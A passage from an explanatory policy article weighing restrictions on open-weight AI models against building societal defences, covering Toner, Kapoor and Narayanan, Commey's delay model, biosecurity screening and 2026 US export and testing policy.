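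She suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and planning for recovery from a major cyberattack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment and researching vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

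Toner concedes the plan could fail. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and a risk of losing control of AI systems, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances". Even one threat could be too much if the buffer were very short, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Booz Allen's test, in which an attack harness brought Claude Sonnet roughly level with Mythos, suggests such a jump is possible.

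The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. When Toner presses advocates of nonproliferation, she finds that many want open releases delayed by a year or two, which she could support. Many also worry at least as much about AI systems taking over as about terrorists, and Toner doesn't claim adaptation would deal with a takeover.

### Preparing at several points

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

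They give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. The company can make staff names harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails and limit who can open sensitive files (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). None of these measures depends on which model the criminal used or where it came from.

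Several imperfect measures can together give good protection. If avoidance prevents half of all attempts, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedies halve the damage from those that succeed, only 5% of the original damage remains. This assumes that the measures fail independently, but a skilled attacker will look for an attack that all of them are weak against.

In a spring 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. They estimate that restricting access gains "a few months". They think a longer delay would require governments to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit where researchers can work.

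Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some restrictions. They regard export controls on chips as modest, and they think voluntary tests before release could give defenders useful time. They set a higher bar for measures that act on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, burden companies instead of attackers, or bypass the normal lawmaking process.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that searches for flaws automatically. For years, anyone has been able to download such tools, which find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited most, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. However, many of these tools only point to a flaw, whereas the newest models can also build the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that earlier transitions were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

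The weak point of Kapoor and Narayanan's plan is its reliance on government. Better defences for schools, hospitals and power grids require money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies, while the president can act alone to restrict a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US federal government is not known for competence at this kind of work. They still prefer to improve it, because it will need the same skills to deal with future technologies.

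### Longer delays and faster defences

A restriction delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model, which leads Commey to ask who those people are. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal the weights or distill the model, but a volunteer who maintains a free software package probably can't.

In Commey's baseline, skilled attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders need 1.43 years, though both figures are assumed rather than measured. After one year, 61% of the skilled attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so an immediate open release would have given access to the remaining 39% and 50%. It would also have given access to nearly all the opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route, so the case for restriction is much stronger against them than against skilled attackers.

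A compromise is to give selected defenders a model first and publish it later, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Suppose a defence takes 1/μ years to deploy on average, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ a year, and the developer publishes after τ years. Under Commey's assumptions, the chance that the defence is in place before attackers have the capability is

μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

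The table uses Commey's baseline for attackers, λ = 0.95.

| Average time to deploy the defence | Publication after 5 months | Publication after 10 months | No publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 71% | 80% | 81% |
| 6 months | 48% | 62% | 68% |
| 12 months | 29% | 41% | 51% |
| 24 months | 16% | 24% | 34% |

For a defence that takes a year, doubling the delay from five months to ten raises the chance of success from 29% to 41%. Halving the defence time instead raises it to 48%. Faster defence helps more because attackers keep looking for substitutes during a longer delay. If they had no other route, the two changes would help equally. Faster defence may also cost more, which the formula does not include.

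The bottom row is too optimistic for biology, because the formula sets no minimum time for the work. A vaccine that takes at least a year to develop would not be ready by the end of a ten-month delay unless work on it began before the delay did.

Commey uses a model to compare four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The model helps people see what they need to measure, but they can't choose a policy from the model alone.

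### Biology and open weights

Biological defences are slow to build, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins call perfect resilience to pathogens "nearly impossible".

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that governments can already make the physical steps of an attack harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also recommend screening, surveillance and stockpiles. The two pairs disagree about whether these measures would make it safe enough to let a dangerous model spread, and nobody has shown that they would.

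Another difficulty is that safeguards don't last on open-weight models. Leicht reports that US officials agreed to the release of Claude Fable 5 only after Anthropic showed them its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests so that the model refuses them. If officials demanded the same level of safety from open and closed models, few highly capable open ones would pass.

Leicht suggests research into removing a model's dangerous abilities so that others can't restore them with further training. GLM-5.3 is a discouraging example, since Z.ai greatly improved the model's hacking skill through post-training alone. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff and computers, though, so a method that made the dangerous skill expensive to restore would still lengthen the delay.

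*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes to judge a release partly by how much harm society can absorb. By that standard, a model that is too dangerous to publish this year could become acceptable after defences improve. This fits Toner's approach well, but it is hard to apply to a model that people in any country can download, because a country with good defences might tolerate a release that its neighbour can't.

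### What Washington considered in 2026

The US government restricted closed models in 2026 but not open ones. The June ban on Anthropic's models began when the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality. A government can't withdraw a model this way once its weights have been published.

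The voluntary testing framework that followed the June executive order covers only closed models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, confirmed the exemption with three people familiar with the policy. The exemption may not be permanent. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

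Supporters and critics of the exemption for open models both had reasonable arguments. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues that applying the same checks to open and closed models would create paperwork without equal protection. A commentary in Tech Policy Press says that banning open models is a terrible idea but that there is no reason to exempt their developers from reducing foreseeable risks. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions.

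Officials considered separate measures against Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describe the main ones.

| Measure | Whom it would affect most directly |
| --- | --- |
| Let companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | American hosting companies |
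| Put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would require a licence for access to their technology | American users and partners |
| Impose sanctions for theft through distillation | Chinese laboratories |
| Make companies disclose their use of Chinese models | American businesses such as Airbnb |

AsiaOne reported that by 20 November officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action" against the Chinese companies, although the chip rule that took effect the day before limits the computers they can rent. The officials were considering disclosure because it would discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing as much as new restrictions might. The government has itself used an Alibaba model on a website for searching proposed regulations.

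Most of these measures would slow adoption by American businesses rather than the spread of the capability. Criminals who download Kimi K3, for example, won't disclose it on a website. Sanctions could matter more if they persuaded a laboratory to stop publishing weights, but they might also give it less reason to cooperate.

Restricting American open-weight developers alone would do even less. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so attackers would still get them just as soon. Just Security adds that governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere would build on Chinese models instead. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

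### What would change each side's mind

Advocates of restriction take the lag of only a few months as evidence that controls are too weak, but Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from it that controls gain too little to justify their downsides. The number of months a restriction adds to the lag is more useful to know than the lag's total length.

The November chip rule and the new safeguards against distillation will help test whether restrictions can lengthen the delay. If no open-weight model matches today's best closed models by the end of 2027, supporters of resilience should accept that restrictions can gain more than a few months. If several match them by the spring, advocates of restriction should doubt that these controls are enough. One release wouldn't settle the question, because the lag for an individual model can vary by a couple of months for other reasons.

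The time defences need is easier to measure. For software, someone could record what share of hospitals, utilities and small businesses have installed an important fix after 30, 90 and 180 days. If most had installed it within 90 days, Toner's plan would look practical even with a five-month buffer. If half were still exposed after a year, a longer delay would be much more valuable, but so would helping the organisations that are slow to update.

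Whether AI favours attackers or defenders could differ between fields. In software, the best evidence would be the share of serious flaws that attackers use before users have the fix. A steady rise in that share after each open release would count against Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent, and a fall would support it. In biology, it would be irresponsible to wait for an attack to settle the argument, but governments could pay trusted teams to try to order dangerous materials. The case for permanent restriction would be weaker if screening stopped nearly all of these orders, and stronger if many still got through after years of effort.

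The last disagreement is over whether the few laboratories that supply the best open-weight models would agree to wait. One refusal is enough to end the delay. If each of five suppliers had an 80% chance of agreeing and decided independently, there would be only a 33% chance that all five would agree. But most of the leading suppliers are in China, so the Chinese government could require them all to wait. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite being enemies, which gives some reason for hope.

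Z.ai's two-week wait is the clearest example of delay so far. If a Chinese laboratory held back a dangerous model for six months, or the two governments agreed on a common rule, sceptics would have to take coordinated delay more seriously. If a supplier published a model after testers had warned that it could help make a biological weapon, advocates of restriction would have to stop relying on voluntary restraint. Toner could support a year's wait by five laboratories without changing her argument, because it would not require surveillance of anyone else. The delay would last only until a sixth developer could afford to build the same model and chose to publish it.
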